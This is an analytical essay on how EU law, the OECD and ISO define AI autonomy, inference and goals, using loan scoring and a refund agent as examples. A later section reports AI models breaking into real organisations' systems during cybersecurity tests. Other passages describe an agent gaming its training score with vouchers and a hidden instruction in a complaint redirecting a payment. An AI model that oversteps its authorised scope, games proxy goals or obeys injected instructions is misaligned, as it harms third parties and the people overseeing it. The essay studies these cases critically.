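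But a rule's origin does have some effect on who can answer for it. The manager can explain why a missed payment subtracts five points, and a colleague can argue with the explanation. The explanation for the fitted weight is that it matched the records best. If one branch had recorded missed payments wrongly for years, the mistake would have entered the weights without anyone deciding that it should. A manager could read a fitted formula with only three weights, think about it and adopt it as bank policy, which would remove most of the difference, but nobody can do that with a billion weights. A rule's origin therefore seems to indicate whether a person has considered it, fairly reliably for large models but poorly for small ones.

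Real scorecards can come nearly as close as the imaginary ones. Poretschkin built two from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers. For one of them, software chose where to divide each fact into ranges and which facts to use. For the other, people made these choices by hand after studying tables of default rates. Logistic regression then supplied the points for both. The points for earlier payments that were 30 to 59 days late came out almost identical:

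| Late payments | Software chose the ranges | People chose the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| One | −13 | −14 |
| Two or more | −28 | −29 |

The scorecards also separated good from bad borrowers about equally well, with results of 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a measure where 1 is perfect. They differed more on monthly income, which the software divided into eight ranges with limits such as 3,332.50, while the people used five ranges with round numbers.

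Poretschkin nevertheless assigns the two scorecards to different levels on a scale of how much the data settle:

| Level | What the data settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Plain logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several listed options to use | Automatic selection of the facts that count |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees |
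| 4 | Also the features that the rule works with | Neural networks, language models |

The scorecard with software-chosen ranges is at level 3, and the one with hand-chosen ranges is at level 1. On the same scale, the manager's loan score would be at level 0 and the fitted one at level 1. Human intervention can also lower a system's level. If an expert merges two of the ranges the software chose, the scorecard stays at level 3, but if the expert replaces them all, it loses that part of its capability to infer.

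### Whether a coin flip adds autonomy

Suppose the manager adds a rule to the hand-written score that an applicant with exactly 12 points gets the loan only if a coin lands heads. Then even the manager can't predict whether the applicant with four years in work and one missed payment will get the loan.

If going beyond instructions means that the instructions leave the outcome open, the coin has made the program autonomous. That can't be right. The manager decided when to flip the coin, what the odds are and what each side means. The coin supplies a fact, much as the application form supplies an income, and a written rule covers every value the fact can take. (In software the "coin" is usually a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, so at the level of machine code even the flip is predetermined.)

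The fitted score is the opposite case, since anyone can calculate its result by hand but no person chose its weights. This weakens an argument in *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) by AFME, the lobby group for Europe's large banks. AFME argues that static logistic regression models should not count as AI, partly because they are deterministic. But a huge neural network with frozen weights can also be deterministic, and the manager's formula with the coin is not.

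Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the refund agent may give different answers to the same complaint. If engineers switched off the draw, the replies would become repeatable, but the agent would still handle complaints in ways that nobody wrote down.

Randomness does matter when a program uses it to try things and keeps what worked, which is learning by trial and error. For example, the bank's software might flip a coin to decide whether to lend to each borderline applicant, record who repays, and raise the odds of approval for the kinds of applicant who did. After a thousand loans, the odds would reflect how borrowers behaved rather than what the manager chose.

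### Rules "defined solely by natural persons"

The AI Act defines autonomy by human involvement. It covers the idea of going beyond instructions in a separate condition, that an AI system must infer from its input "how to generate outputs". Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", such as a benefits calculator.

The older meaning of autonomy is close to going beyond predetermined instructions. Poretschkin cites the standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, in which a machine is more autonomous the more it relies on its own perceptions and learning, and the less on knowledge its designer built in. The Act mostly covers this idea under "infers" instead of "autonomy", though the Commission's explanation of autonomy also mentions output that a human has not "explicitly and exactly specified".

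Read literally, the word "solely" sets as low a threshold as the Parliament's wording did, since a system with even one fitted weight loses the exclusion. The manager's loan score therefore stays outside the Act, but these words do not exclude the fitted score, though it may be excluded on other grounds.

Earlier drafts named specific techniques. According to Poretschkin, the Commission's 2021 draft had an annex that listed general statistical and optimisation methods alongside machine learning, and critics objected that it would cover a lot of conventional software. The Council, which represents the member states, replaced the annex with recitals that still named logistic regression as a machine learning technique. The final text names no particular method. The aim, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, was to provide legal certainty and enough flexibility for rapid technical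 change, though these two aims are in tension.

Companies could also evade a test based on origin. A bank, for example, could fit the weights to its old loans, delete the learning program and have a manager type 2, 3 and −5 into a spreadsheet as official policy. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn in *What are AI systems?* of this kind of regulatory arbitrage, where a rule-based system incorporates the results of statistics or machine learning. Their examples include COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They also point out that technically simple software can produce high-risk outcomes.

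The European Commission's guidelines partly resolve this by defining basic data processing as software with no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". The bank's spreadsheet had a learning stage, so it falls outside that definition. But this only helps if the authorities can discover that stage. It is also unclear how far back they should look, since a manager who has read a published statistical study of defaults is also using learned results.

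Meinel and colleagues prefer "limited controllability" to technical complexity as a criterion. It is closer to what people fear about these systems, but it would probably require judging case by case how much control is enough.

### Expert systems, chess programs and averages

A system that follows human-written rules can still fall under the EU AI Act. Recital 12 also covers approaches that "infer from encoded knowledge", and the European Commission cites early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. Doctors supplied their knowledge as facts and rules, which a separate program, the inference engine, applied to a patient's symptoms.

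For example, one rule might connect a fever and a stiff neck with suspected meningitis, and another might connect suspected meningitis with an urgent test. Given the symptoms, the engine applies the first rule, then the second, and recommends the test, even though no doctor wrote a rule linking those symptoms directly to the test. In a large system, the engine may reach conclusions that surprise the doctors who wrote the rules.

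But the benefits calculator also combines rules. A programmer could rewrite its rules as entries in a knowledge base and let an inference engine find the order in which to apply them. The program would then look much more like an expert system, although every family would receive the same payment. In such borderline cases, the Act's classification seems to depend on how programmers organise the rules, which has even less to do with what affects a family than the origin of a weight does.

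The Commission's guidelines leave the difficulty unresolved. They list searching and sorting among the operations by which knowledge-based systems "reason", but treat a database that sorts or filters customers as outside the definition. A later passage also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic expert systems that count as AI.

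A minimax chess program looks at its possible moves and the opponent's possible replies, and scores each resulting position with a formula that people wrote, for example one point for a pawn and nine for a queen. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply worst for the program. Suppose move A leads to positions worth 3 or −5, depending on the reply, and move B to positions worth 1 or 0. The program plays B because B's worst result is 0, while A's is −5.

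Nobody told the program to play B in that position. Good programs of this kind look many moves ahead and easily beat the people who wrote them. The Commission nevertheless excludes them as "classical heuristics", because they apply predefined rules and need no prior learning from data. The same reason would also exclude expert systems. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, and minimax is a search method.

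Simple predictions also fall outside the definition, because they use data but not in a sophisticated way. If the temperatures of the past week were 14, 15, 16, 15, 14, 17 and 14 degrees, a program that predicts their average will forecast 15 for tomorrow. No person chose the number 15, so the program goes beyond its instructions if the test is strictly where the output came from. The Parliament accepted something like this in 2020 when it counted "simple statistics" as AI. The Commission excludes such systems because a basic statistical rule can match their performance.

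The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, and critics responded within weeks. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), called performance an excuse for leaving out techniques that the Commission admits may be machine learning. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, found circular reasoning in the passage stating that spreadsheets are not AI systems as long as they do not include AI functions. The sentences they criticized are still in the July version.

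In the Commission's defence, a test of origin with no exceptions would cover every program that calculates an average from data, and hardly anyone wants that. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and asks for an assessment of each system. Most of these borderline cases matter little in practice. A chess program would face no high-risk duties even if it counted as AI, because the Act does not list chess as a high-risk use. The exclusions matter when a simple method is used for a listed purpose, such as scoring applicants for credit.

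### The dispute over regression

Banks have used logistic regression to score borrowers for decades. Whether those scores count as AI depends largely on paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines, which excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission explains that such models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'".

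This exclusion could cover regression itself, or only software that makes other calculations faster. ICCL favours the second, narrower reading, relying on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models". A regression that helps decide who receives public benefits belongs to the decision-making model, so in ICCL's view it is an AI system.

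Poretschkin finds the paragraph confusing under either reading. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, so a model with that capacity cannot be basic data processing. Fitting a regression involves optimisation, because the program minimises a loss, but so does training a neural network. If the Act excludes regression, it may not cover level 1 systems, its coverage of level 2 is doubtful, and it covers levels 3 and 4. If fitting parameters counts as deriving a model from data, the Act covers level 1 as well.

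The Commission adds that long-established use can indicate basic data processing. ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre", and early expert systems are a counterexample, since the guidelines count them as AI despite their age. A method's age may be some evidence that people understand it well, but we can't tell from its age whether it infers anything.

The European Central Bank (2026) makes a better case for leaving regression out. In a March 2026 opinion, it asked the EU to state expressly that linear and logistic regressions used for credit scoring are not high-risk AI systems. A small and stable set of parameters fully explains how these models work, and statisticians have good tools for checking the influence of each one. Banking supervisors already examine the models closely. In the ECB's view, extra duties would cost a lot and reduce the risk very little, because lawmakers designed them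 for opaque systems.

This argument is about whether people can understand a rule, not who wrote it. It fits the loan score with three weights well, because the manager can read the fitted version as easily as the hand-written one. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, opposes the exclusion because regressions can seriously affect people's rights in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare decisions. That is a sound argument for protecting applicants, but as a reading of "infers" it is too broad, because it would also cover the benefits calculator, which can affect people's rights just as seriously.

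Even an explicit exclusion might help banks less than they expect. In Poretschkin's experiment, both scorecards ended with logistic regression, but for one of them software had already built the ranges from the data. Anyone who looked only at the last step would misclassify that scorecard. The central bank partly anticipates this problem, since it limits its request to standalone regressions and allows for a different result when they are part of a more complex system.

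The European Commission has since made the boundary less clear. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for the definition. But their examples of AI systems exempt from the high-risk rules include a grade calculator. It computes a weighted average, so a student with a 6 on a test worth 40% and an 8 on one worth 60% would get 7.2.

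That is a weighted sum whose weights people chose, like the manager's loan score. AFME objects that the calculator "infers nothing, learns nothing" and so should never have needed an exemption. AFME is right, and the example contradicts the 2025 guidelines, unless the Commission had in mind an AI component that it did not describe. In June 2026, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) found that financial companies still struggled to work out which of their existing systems are AI systems.

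### When the instruction is a sentence

The shop manager's request to clear the refund backlog by Friday is a predetermined instruction in the sense that the manager set it before the agent started, but it doesn't include any of the steps.

Even an instruction that looks like a rule can leave many cases undecided. Suppose the shop tells the agent to refund customers whose goods arrived damaged. For a conventional program, somebody would have to turn "damaged" into something a computer can check, such as a return code, and decide in advance what to do about an intact lamp in a crushed box. The agent receives the instruction, the complaint and a photograph, and its trained language model produces an answer about the crushed box that nobody at the shop had considered. A person wrote the rule, but the training did much to settle which cases it covers, so it would be hard to call the rule "defined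 solely by natural persons".

More precise wording leaves the agent less to decide. If the shop writes "refund every order under 50 euros with return code 7", an agent that follows the sentence perfectly does the same as a two-line program. As with the loan score, the same behaviour comes from different sources. But unlike with the program, nobody can be sure from reading the sentence that the agent will obey it perfectly. The shop has to test for that, and an odd case may still go wrong, for instance when a customer writes that the warehouse entered the wrong code and it should have been a 7.

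It also matters where the shop puts a limit. If the payment software blocks every transfer above 200 euros, the block works whatever text the language model generates, whereas a limit written only in the agent's instructions depends on how the model interprets it. The software block is not always better, since it would allow two payments of 150 euros to the same customer unless a programmer had anticipated this. An agent that reads the written limit might or might not recognise the second payment as a breach.

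People often fix in advance what an agent may not do and let it choose the steps. AFME describes a bank's assistant that retrieves documents, identifies missing items, looks up internal policies and drafts a credit memo for a human reviewer. It chooses among its tools while it runs, but its design and controls keep it from scoring the applicant or recommending approval. Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose similar limits for contracts, with a "traffic light" system that authorises an agent's tasks in stages according to their risk and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

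Agents can write programs too. If 3,000 customers complain about the same late delivery, the refund agent might write and run a short program that pays each of them 5 euros. The program has no learned weights, and it would be basic data processing if an employee had written it. But no natural person defined its rules, so the exclusion in recital 12 does not seem to apply. If a programmer at the shop later reads the program, approves it and installs it permanently, unchanged, its rules arguably become rules defined by a person.

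## What it means to stay tied to the developer's goal

The shop's refund agent can choose its own steps, and even write its own programs, while still working on the backlog that the manager wants cleared. The second half of the Parliament's definition covers this combination, in which an autonomous system goes beyond its instructions even though its behaviour is "constrained by, and targeted at" fulfilling its goal and the developer's other design choices. The goal is easy to name for a machine with one builder and one job, such as the street sweeper. It is harder to name when several people give a system goals, or when a system does well by one description of its goal and badly by another.

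### Whose goal counts

The European Parliament's text refers to "the goal it was given" without specifying who gives the system that goal. The phrase "other relevant design choices made by its developer" suggests that the goal is one of the developer's choices, but the wording does not rule out a goal given by someone else.

The French wording is a little clearer than the English. In the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), a committee report that repeats the definition for military and civil uses of AI, the system's behaviour aims at its goal, while both the goal and the developer's other choices constrain it. The English, read strictly, has the system aiming at "fulfilling" design choices, which makes little sense. Like the English, the French does not specify who assigns the goal.

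This gap hardly matters for the loan-scoring model. The bank's engineers chose to minimise prediction errors, and a loan officer who reads the score cannot change that. The refund agent is more complicated, because one company trained the language model, a software firm turned it into a product, and the shop manager asked it to clear the backlog by Friday. If only developers' goals count, the manager's request is not the agent's goal in the legal sense, even though it prompted the agent to act. If users' goals count too, the agent's goal can change with each request, so the tie is much looser.

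Some engineers have been more explicit about who sets the goal. According to bidt, the US standards agency NIST defines the autonomy of unmanned systems as an ability to achieve goals that a human operator or another system assigns. That definition would cover the manager's request and even a task that one agent gives another.

A stranger can also supply a goal. Suppose a customer hides a sentence in a complaint telling the agent to send 500 euros to a certain account, and the agent does so. Its behaviour is then aimed at a goal that a person gave it, but the person is a thief. The Parliament dealt with interference in the liability rules and left it out of the definition. Under Article 8, the operator must still pay if a third party modified the system's functioning or effects and nobody can trace that person, or the person has no money. (The shop might dispute whether a misleading email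 "modifies" anything.)

The draft also defines control as any action by an operator that influences how the system runs, including determining its input. The manager therefore exercises control by writing the request, whether or not the request is "the goal". A court usually could have decided who pays without knowing whose goal it was.

### One agent, four goals

Even with only one developer, there may be several goals to choose from. Suppose the software firm trained the refund agent with a score that adds 10 points for every complaint a customer closes and subtracts 0.1 points for every euro paid out. The shop owes a customer 40 euros for a broken lamp. A refund always closes the complaint, so it scores 10 − 4 = 6. A 10-euro voucher scores 10 − 1 = 9 if the customer accepts it. If 80% of customers accept and the others get nothing and leave their complaints open, vouchers score 0.8 × 9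 = 7.2 on average.

Training therefore pushes the agent towards vouchers, which the firm never wanted. The firm used closed complaints as a sign that customers had received what the shop owed them, but the agent could close a complaint even when they hadn't.

| Possible goal | Who set it | Do vouchers serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective: a high score | The software firm | Yes |
| Stated purpose: settle complaints under the shop's refund policy | The software firm | No |
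| Request: clear the backlog by Friday | The shop manager | Yes |
| Sub-goal: persuade customers to take vouchers | Nobody; it emerged in training | Yes |

The agent is still tied to its goal under three of these descriptions, and the vouchers are a departure only if the goal is the stated purpose. The customer with the broken lamp would presumably choose the stated purpose. But the Parliament's text fits the training objective at least as well, because a scoring rule is clearly a design choice.

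Sub-goals are usually harmless. The agent has to get a photograph of the lamp before it can settle the complaint, but getting the photograph is a step toward settling it, not a new goal. Persuading customers to take vouchers is also a means to an end, but that end is not the developer's goal.

### Objectives and intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, while the Parliament's word "goal" covers both. Under the European Commission's guidelines, objectives are internal to the system and concern its tasks and their results, while the intended purpose also includes the context of use and how people must operate the system.

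The Commission gives the example of a company's internal virtual assistant. Its objectives may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose may be to help one department with certain tasks. That purpose might require documents of a particular length or format, and questions from the department's own field. The purpose also depends on things outside the software, such as the surrounding workflow and the instructions for use.

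The assistant can therefore meet its objectives and still fail its purpose. If the payroll department loads tax tables that are three years old, the assistant may report them accurately, but every payslip will be wrong. A provider who tests only how accurately the assistant reports the tables would not notice the problem.

The guidelines recognise both explicit objectives, which a developer encodes in the system, and implicit ones, which people have to deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Implicit objectives may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, so the Act does not require anyone to have given the system its objective. The refund agent remains an AI system whether it issues vouchers because of a scoring rule, the manager's deadline or a tendency that nobody can explain.

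Deducing the goal from the system's behaviour would make the Parliament's goal clause useless, because any behaviour would then fit the goal. An agent that deletes every complaint unread, for example, would have the implicit objective of an empty mailbox. This matters little in the AI Act, because its definition requires only that the system have some objective. But the Parliament's clause makes sense only if one can identify the goal before looking at what the system does.

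### Why the OECD dropped "human-defined"

Until 2023, the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The member countries then deleted "human-defined" and added "explicit or implicit objectives", which the AI Act also uses. The OECD explained that the change reflects a scientific consensus that objectives can be implicit, including when a system "is capable of learning new objectives".

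One of its examples is ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody programmed explicitly. The model acquired them partly by imitating human-written text and partly from people's feedback on its replies. The term "human-defined" would have been half true at best, because humans supplied all the material but did not define the resulting objectives.

The OECD says that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who started the development process, even when the objectives are implicit. It adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. But it also accepts that engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in their training data, which is hard to reconcile with "always" unless "traced" is meant in a very weak sense.

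The claim is easy to establish for the loan model, because its goal traces back to the engineers who decided to minimise errors. It is harder to establish for the vouchers. An investigator with access to the training records could find the scoring rule and the employee who chose 10 points and 0.1 points, but that employee wasn't thinking of vouchers when choosing a rule that favours them.

Suppose instead that the scoring rule was sound, and that the language model learned to placate customers from millions of emails in its training data. Then the engineers who started the training, the people who wrote the emails and the people who rated the model's replies all contributed to the habit, though none of them had this shop's customers in mind. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, which decides to telephone customers at night because more of them answer, tracing the calls back to people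 takes even more steps.

As with anything people build, a person always started the process that produced an AI system's objective, even though often no one chose that particular objective. The OECD's sentence is true in the sense that someone started the process, which is enough to show that there is someone to hold responsible. But this does not ensure that the system pursues what that person wanted.

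In 2020 the Parliament was more cautious, noting that harm involving AI is "nearly always" the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable, so that victims would not have to trace the harm back to a decision.

### Two readings of "despite"

The Parliament's definition is unclear about whether a system must stay tied to its goal to count as autonomous. That depends on whether "despite" introduces a concession or a condition.

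In ordinary English, "despite" introduces a concession. "She finished the marathon despite a cold" doesn't mean that the race was open only to people with colds. The clause would then address the obvious question of how a machine can be autonomous when people chose its goal. The French version also uses a concessive, "bien que" ("although"). This is weak confirmation, since the French may be only a translation of the English, which Parltrack records in a September 2020 committee amendment to the same file. On this reading, the same systems would count as autonomous if the Parliament had deleted the clause.

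The main argument for treating the "despite" clause as a condition is that lawyers usually assume every part of a definition has some effect, and the committee added "targeted at" to the draft. Other definitions of autonomy, such as acatech's, also include human-set goals. The members wrote in a recital that the "sole task" of AI systems is to serve humanity, so they may have wanted to limit the category to machines that work for people. The word "despite" also implies that what follows it is true. It is at least misleading to say that a woman finished a race despite a cold if she didn't have one.

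But this condition can exclude a malfunctioning system from the definition just when people most need the law to apply. If an update corrupts the street sweeper's software and it starts following pedestrians instead of sweeping, its behaviour is no longer aimed at a clean street, so it no longer counts as "autonomous". The bidt glossary describes a similar flaw in the EU's machinery rules, which define autonomous mobile machinery partly by its working safety functions. If one of those functions fails, the machine is no longer "autonomous", although it would be more natural to conclude that it is no longer safe.

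The condition might have mattered less in court than one would expect. If the sweeper was on the high-risk list, the city would have been strictly liable. The city could have argued that the ban on blaming an "autonomous" activity did not apply because the sweeper was no longer autonomous. But its only excuse would still have been force majeure, and a fault in its own machine hardly counts as that. If the sweeper was not on the list, Article 8 allowed the city two ways of disproving fault, and neither was to show that the machine had departed from its goal.

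The condition would have caused a bigger problem when the Commission decided which systems to list. Only an "autonomously operating AI-system" could be high-risk, so a manufacturer could have argued that harm caused by a sweeper after it stopped pursuing its goal should not count, because the sweeper was no longer operating autonomously. The risk assessment would then have left out the most alarming failures.

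The definition of an AI system required "some degree of autonomy". If "autonomy" has its technical meaning here, a runaway sweeper might not be an AI system, and the pedestrian would lose even the presumption of fault. That result is hard to reconcile with the recital that it should "always be clear" that whoever creates, maintains, controls or interferes with a system is accountable for the harm.

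The condition could work if it applied to the system's design. A sweeper would then be autonomous if its developer gave it a goal and built it to pursue that goal, whatever it did later. The clause would still have a small effect, and the definition would still cover the runaway sweeper. But the text refers to "the system's behaviour", which can change after the system is built.

The AI Act avoids the problem by saying that a system is "designed to operate" with some level of autonomy. The Commission's guidelines add that the elements of the definition need not all be present throughout both the building and the use of the system. The concession is probably the better reading of the Parliament's text. It leaves a clause in the definition that has no effect, but legislators sometimes include words just to reassure people.

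### Harm in pursuit of the assigned task

The dispute over "despite" concerns systems that abandon their goals, but systems that keep to their goals can also do serious harm. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and a target machine and must find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

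Anthropic found that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", and it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. It nevertheless judged their behaviour misaligned. The models were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task, and they tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. (Anthropic has examined three of the incidents in depth and the fourth only in a preliminary way.)

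These models would have satisfied the Parliament's goal clause even as a strict condition, because their behaviour was "targeted at" the exercise from beginning to end. It is more doubtful that the goal also "constrained" them. It kept them looking for the hidden information but did not confine them to the machines the testers had in mind. That limit followed from the purpose of the exercise, which was to measure a model's skills in a closed environment, but the prompts did not mention it.

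More explicit limits might have helped in some cases. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. With another model, clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous.

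Anthropic also built simulated tests that recreated parts of the incidents. In one test, the measured goal was to find hidden information, but the only solution lay outside the exercise's stated scope, so a model could succeed only by doing something the testers did not want. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in roughly 30%.

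The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real situations. Still, models with the same task differed greatly in how far they would go to complete it, so something other than the task must explain the difference. Anthropic's best guess is that changes in training explain at least the decline in biased reasoning, and adding more alignment training did reduce such reasoning on a separate test. In the Parliament's terms, the developer's "other relevant design choices" provided most of the useful constraint, and the goal provided very little.

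### Systems that can change their own goals

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 nearly reverses the goal clause. As quoted by bidt, it calls a system "autonomous" only if it is "capable of modifying" its "intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A car that drives itself to any address its passenger chooses would not qualify unless it could also change the destination or start doing a different job.

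The word "capable" means that a system counts as autonomous before it changes anything. A machine that could replace its goal but has not done so might therefore be autonomous under both the standard and the Parliament's text. Once it replaces the goal, it is still autonomous under the standard, but it no longer meets the Parliament's definition if the goal clause is a condition.

The word "or" also matters, because a system can qualify by changing its domain of use while keeping its goal. The refund agent, for example, might start answering job applications that arrive in the same mailbox. Anthropic's models moved from a closed exercise into real systems without changing their task. Calling this "modifying" the domain is a stretch, though, because the models mostly treated the outside systems as part of the exercise, so they probably misjudged where it ended rather than choosing a new domain.

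ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) became a European standard in June 2023, with its text unchanged. It discusses autonomy under the heading "Autonomy, heteronomy and automation". By this standard, most machines that lawmakers call autonomous are heteronomous, meaning that someone else governs them.

The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act mention the standard when they explain inference, to show that the two accounts are compatible, but not when they explain autonomy. Mentioning it there would have been awkward, because with the standard's definition the Act would cover hardly any of the software it was written to address, and would leave out the loan-scoring model.

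Researchers have tried to keep both meanings by giving them different names. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, the ability to choose actions under goals set from outside, from strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and values. The Parliament's definition describes the weak kind, and the standard comes close to the strong kind. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses a three-level scale from 1990 that allows for agents that develop their own objectives. The paper calls a system fully autonomous only if the system is at the highest level and lacks responsible human oversight, so its definition depends on both goals and human involvement.

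Philosophers disagree about whether a system that pursues a fixed goal without human guidance is autonomous. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig notes that AI researchers generally use "autonomy" to mean operating without human guidance, and assume that the machine has a fixed goal. Totschnig finds this notion "oddly weak" because philosophers usually use the word to mean the capacity to choose one's own goal or principle.

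The origin of a goal may not determine whether a system is autonomous, however. A nurse who works towards a hospital's goals is still autonomous, because the nurse can weigh those goals against others, object to them and resign. By that test, a machine could be autonomous in the stronger sense if it could refuse the goal its developer gave it. But its ability to refuse might depend on the software around it. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

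Many writers on the long-term risks of AI have argued that a machine could never rationally give up its final goal. For example, an agent whose only goal is to process refunds would reject a plan to rewrite itself as a poet, because it would judge the plan by its current goal and a poet would process no refunds. It would reject almost any other change of goal for the same reason.

Totschnig replies that the argument relies on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. A general AI, one with broad abilities, may modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. People can change similarly. A man who has devoted his life to his family's honour may learn enough about the family to conclude that honour was never worth pursuing, and he does not reach that conclusion by calculating how much honour it will produce. Whether machines could change this way is an open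 question, but the argument about the poet does not rule it out, because it starts from the assumption that the agent judges everything by one fixed goal.

The dispute also affects how much a developer can achieve by choosing the right goal. Dennis (2020) explains in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that if a rational agent never acts to change its goal, people who want it to be friendly to humanity must work out how to specify friendliness as a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. That is difficult, and if Totschnig is right, the agent might later change even a perfectly specified goal.

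Under the older view, a perfectly rational machine would never choose to give up its goal, so the goal clause in the Parliament's definition would exclude only machines that malfunction. Totschnig's view implies that the clause could also exclude the most capable machines, once their reasoning had led them to abandon the goals their developers gave them.

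## Independence from human involvement: the wording that became law

The AI Act has nothing like the Parliament's goal clause. The first draft of its definition of an AI system did not require autonomy, and the Council added that requirement in 2022. By then lawmakers used "autonomy" to mean what a system does without human involvement, and they dealt with instructions elsewhere in the text.

### How autonomy entered Article 3(1)

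In April 2021 the Commission proposed to define an AI system as software that was built with at least one of the techniques in an annex and could generate outputs for "human-defined objectives". The definition applied whether or not anyone supervised the software. Autonomy appeared only in a recital, according to which AI systems can have varying levels of it. The Commission had received the Parliament's 2020 definition six months earlier but used none of its wording on instructions.

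The Council's version of December 2022 required an AI system to be "designed to operate with elements of autonomy" and to infer how to achieve its objectives. A recital explained autonomy as the degree to which a system functions without human involvement, and excluded systems that use only rules defined by people. The Council therefore treated independence from human involvement separately from independence from human-defined rules.

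In June 2023 the Parliament kept autonomy in the definition but removed inference and the techniques. That left autonomy as almost the only condition in the article that could distinguish AI from other software that produces predictions or decisions. It did this poorly, because a benefits calculator also decides payments with nobody involved. The Parliament left the distinction to a recital about learning, reasoning and modelling. Less than three years earlier, it had defined autonomy by a system's ability to act beyond its instructions.

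| Version | Autonomy | How outputs arise |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Only in a recital | Through a technique listed in an annex |
| Council, December 2022 | "elements of autonomy" | The system infers how to reach its objectives, using machine learning or encoded knowledge |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "varying levels of autonomy" | No condition in the article |
| Final text, 2024 | "varying levels of autonomy" | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs |

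The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition. They combined the Parliament's phrase about autonomy with the inference requirement in the OECD's new wording.

"Varying levels" of autonomy is a strange condition for a single system to meet, since a spam filter has only one level, and zero might count as a level. The phrase makes more sense in the OECD's 2019 definition, where a separate final sentence described AI systems as a group, saying they "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". In 2023 the OECD's member countries changed that sentence to say that different AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness". The EU kept the older phrase but moved it into the definition itself, so every system has to satisfy it.

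Recital 12 requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The Parliament's 2023 recital had referred to independence from human "controls". "Involvement" is broader, and taken literally would make the test harder to pass, because someone who only types in the data is involved without controlling the result, but the Commission's guidelines reject that reading.

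### Autonomy after delegation

The OECD defines autonomy as "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement" once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. The reference to delegation is useful because no system would be autonomous if all human involvement counted against autonomy. People design every AI system, collect its data and test it, and the OECD notes that human supervision can occur at any of these stages.

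The refund agent's autonomy would therefore depend on how much people are involved after the shop manager hands over the backlog. If an employee approves each payment, the agent still has some autonomy, because it reads the complaint, looks up the order and proposes an amount on its own. If nobody approves the payments, it has more. The engineers' years of work on the language model do not reduce its autonomy in either case.

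Learning without human involvement also counts as autonomy in the OECD's sense. The loan-scoring model calculated its weights without a person choosing them, so it had some autonomy before the bank scored any applicants. This brings back part of the word's older meaning, as does the OECD's remark that some AI systems can generate outputs "without specific instructions from a human". But the OECD treats autonomy as a matter of degree and does not require freedom from instructions.

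Mentioning delegation serves a little of the goal clause's intended purpose, because it reminds the reader that a person started the machine on its task. But the tie is weaker, because autonomy in the OECD's sense does not depend on staying within what that person had in mind. The agent can still count as autonomous when it goes on to offer vouchers, even though the manager delegated refunds.

### What it takes to fail the autonomy test

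The European Commission explains autonomy in paragraphs 14 to 20 of its guidelines on the definition. It describes a range from systems that a person operates entirely by hand to systems that need no human involvement. Only systems designed to operate "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention" fall outside the Act.

Few computerised machines are that manual. A simple crane that moves one joint for each lever its operator pushes would presumably fail the test. A camera drone would pass even with a pilot holding the controls, because its software adjusts the rotors many times a second to keep it level. (Passing this test does not make the drone an AI system, since it must meet the other conditions as well.)

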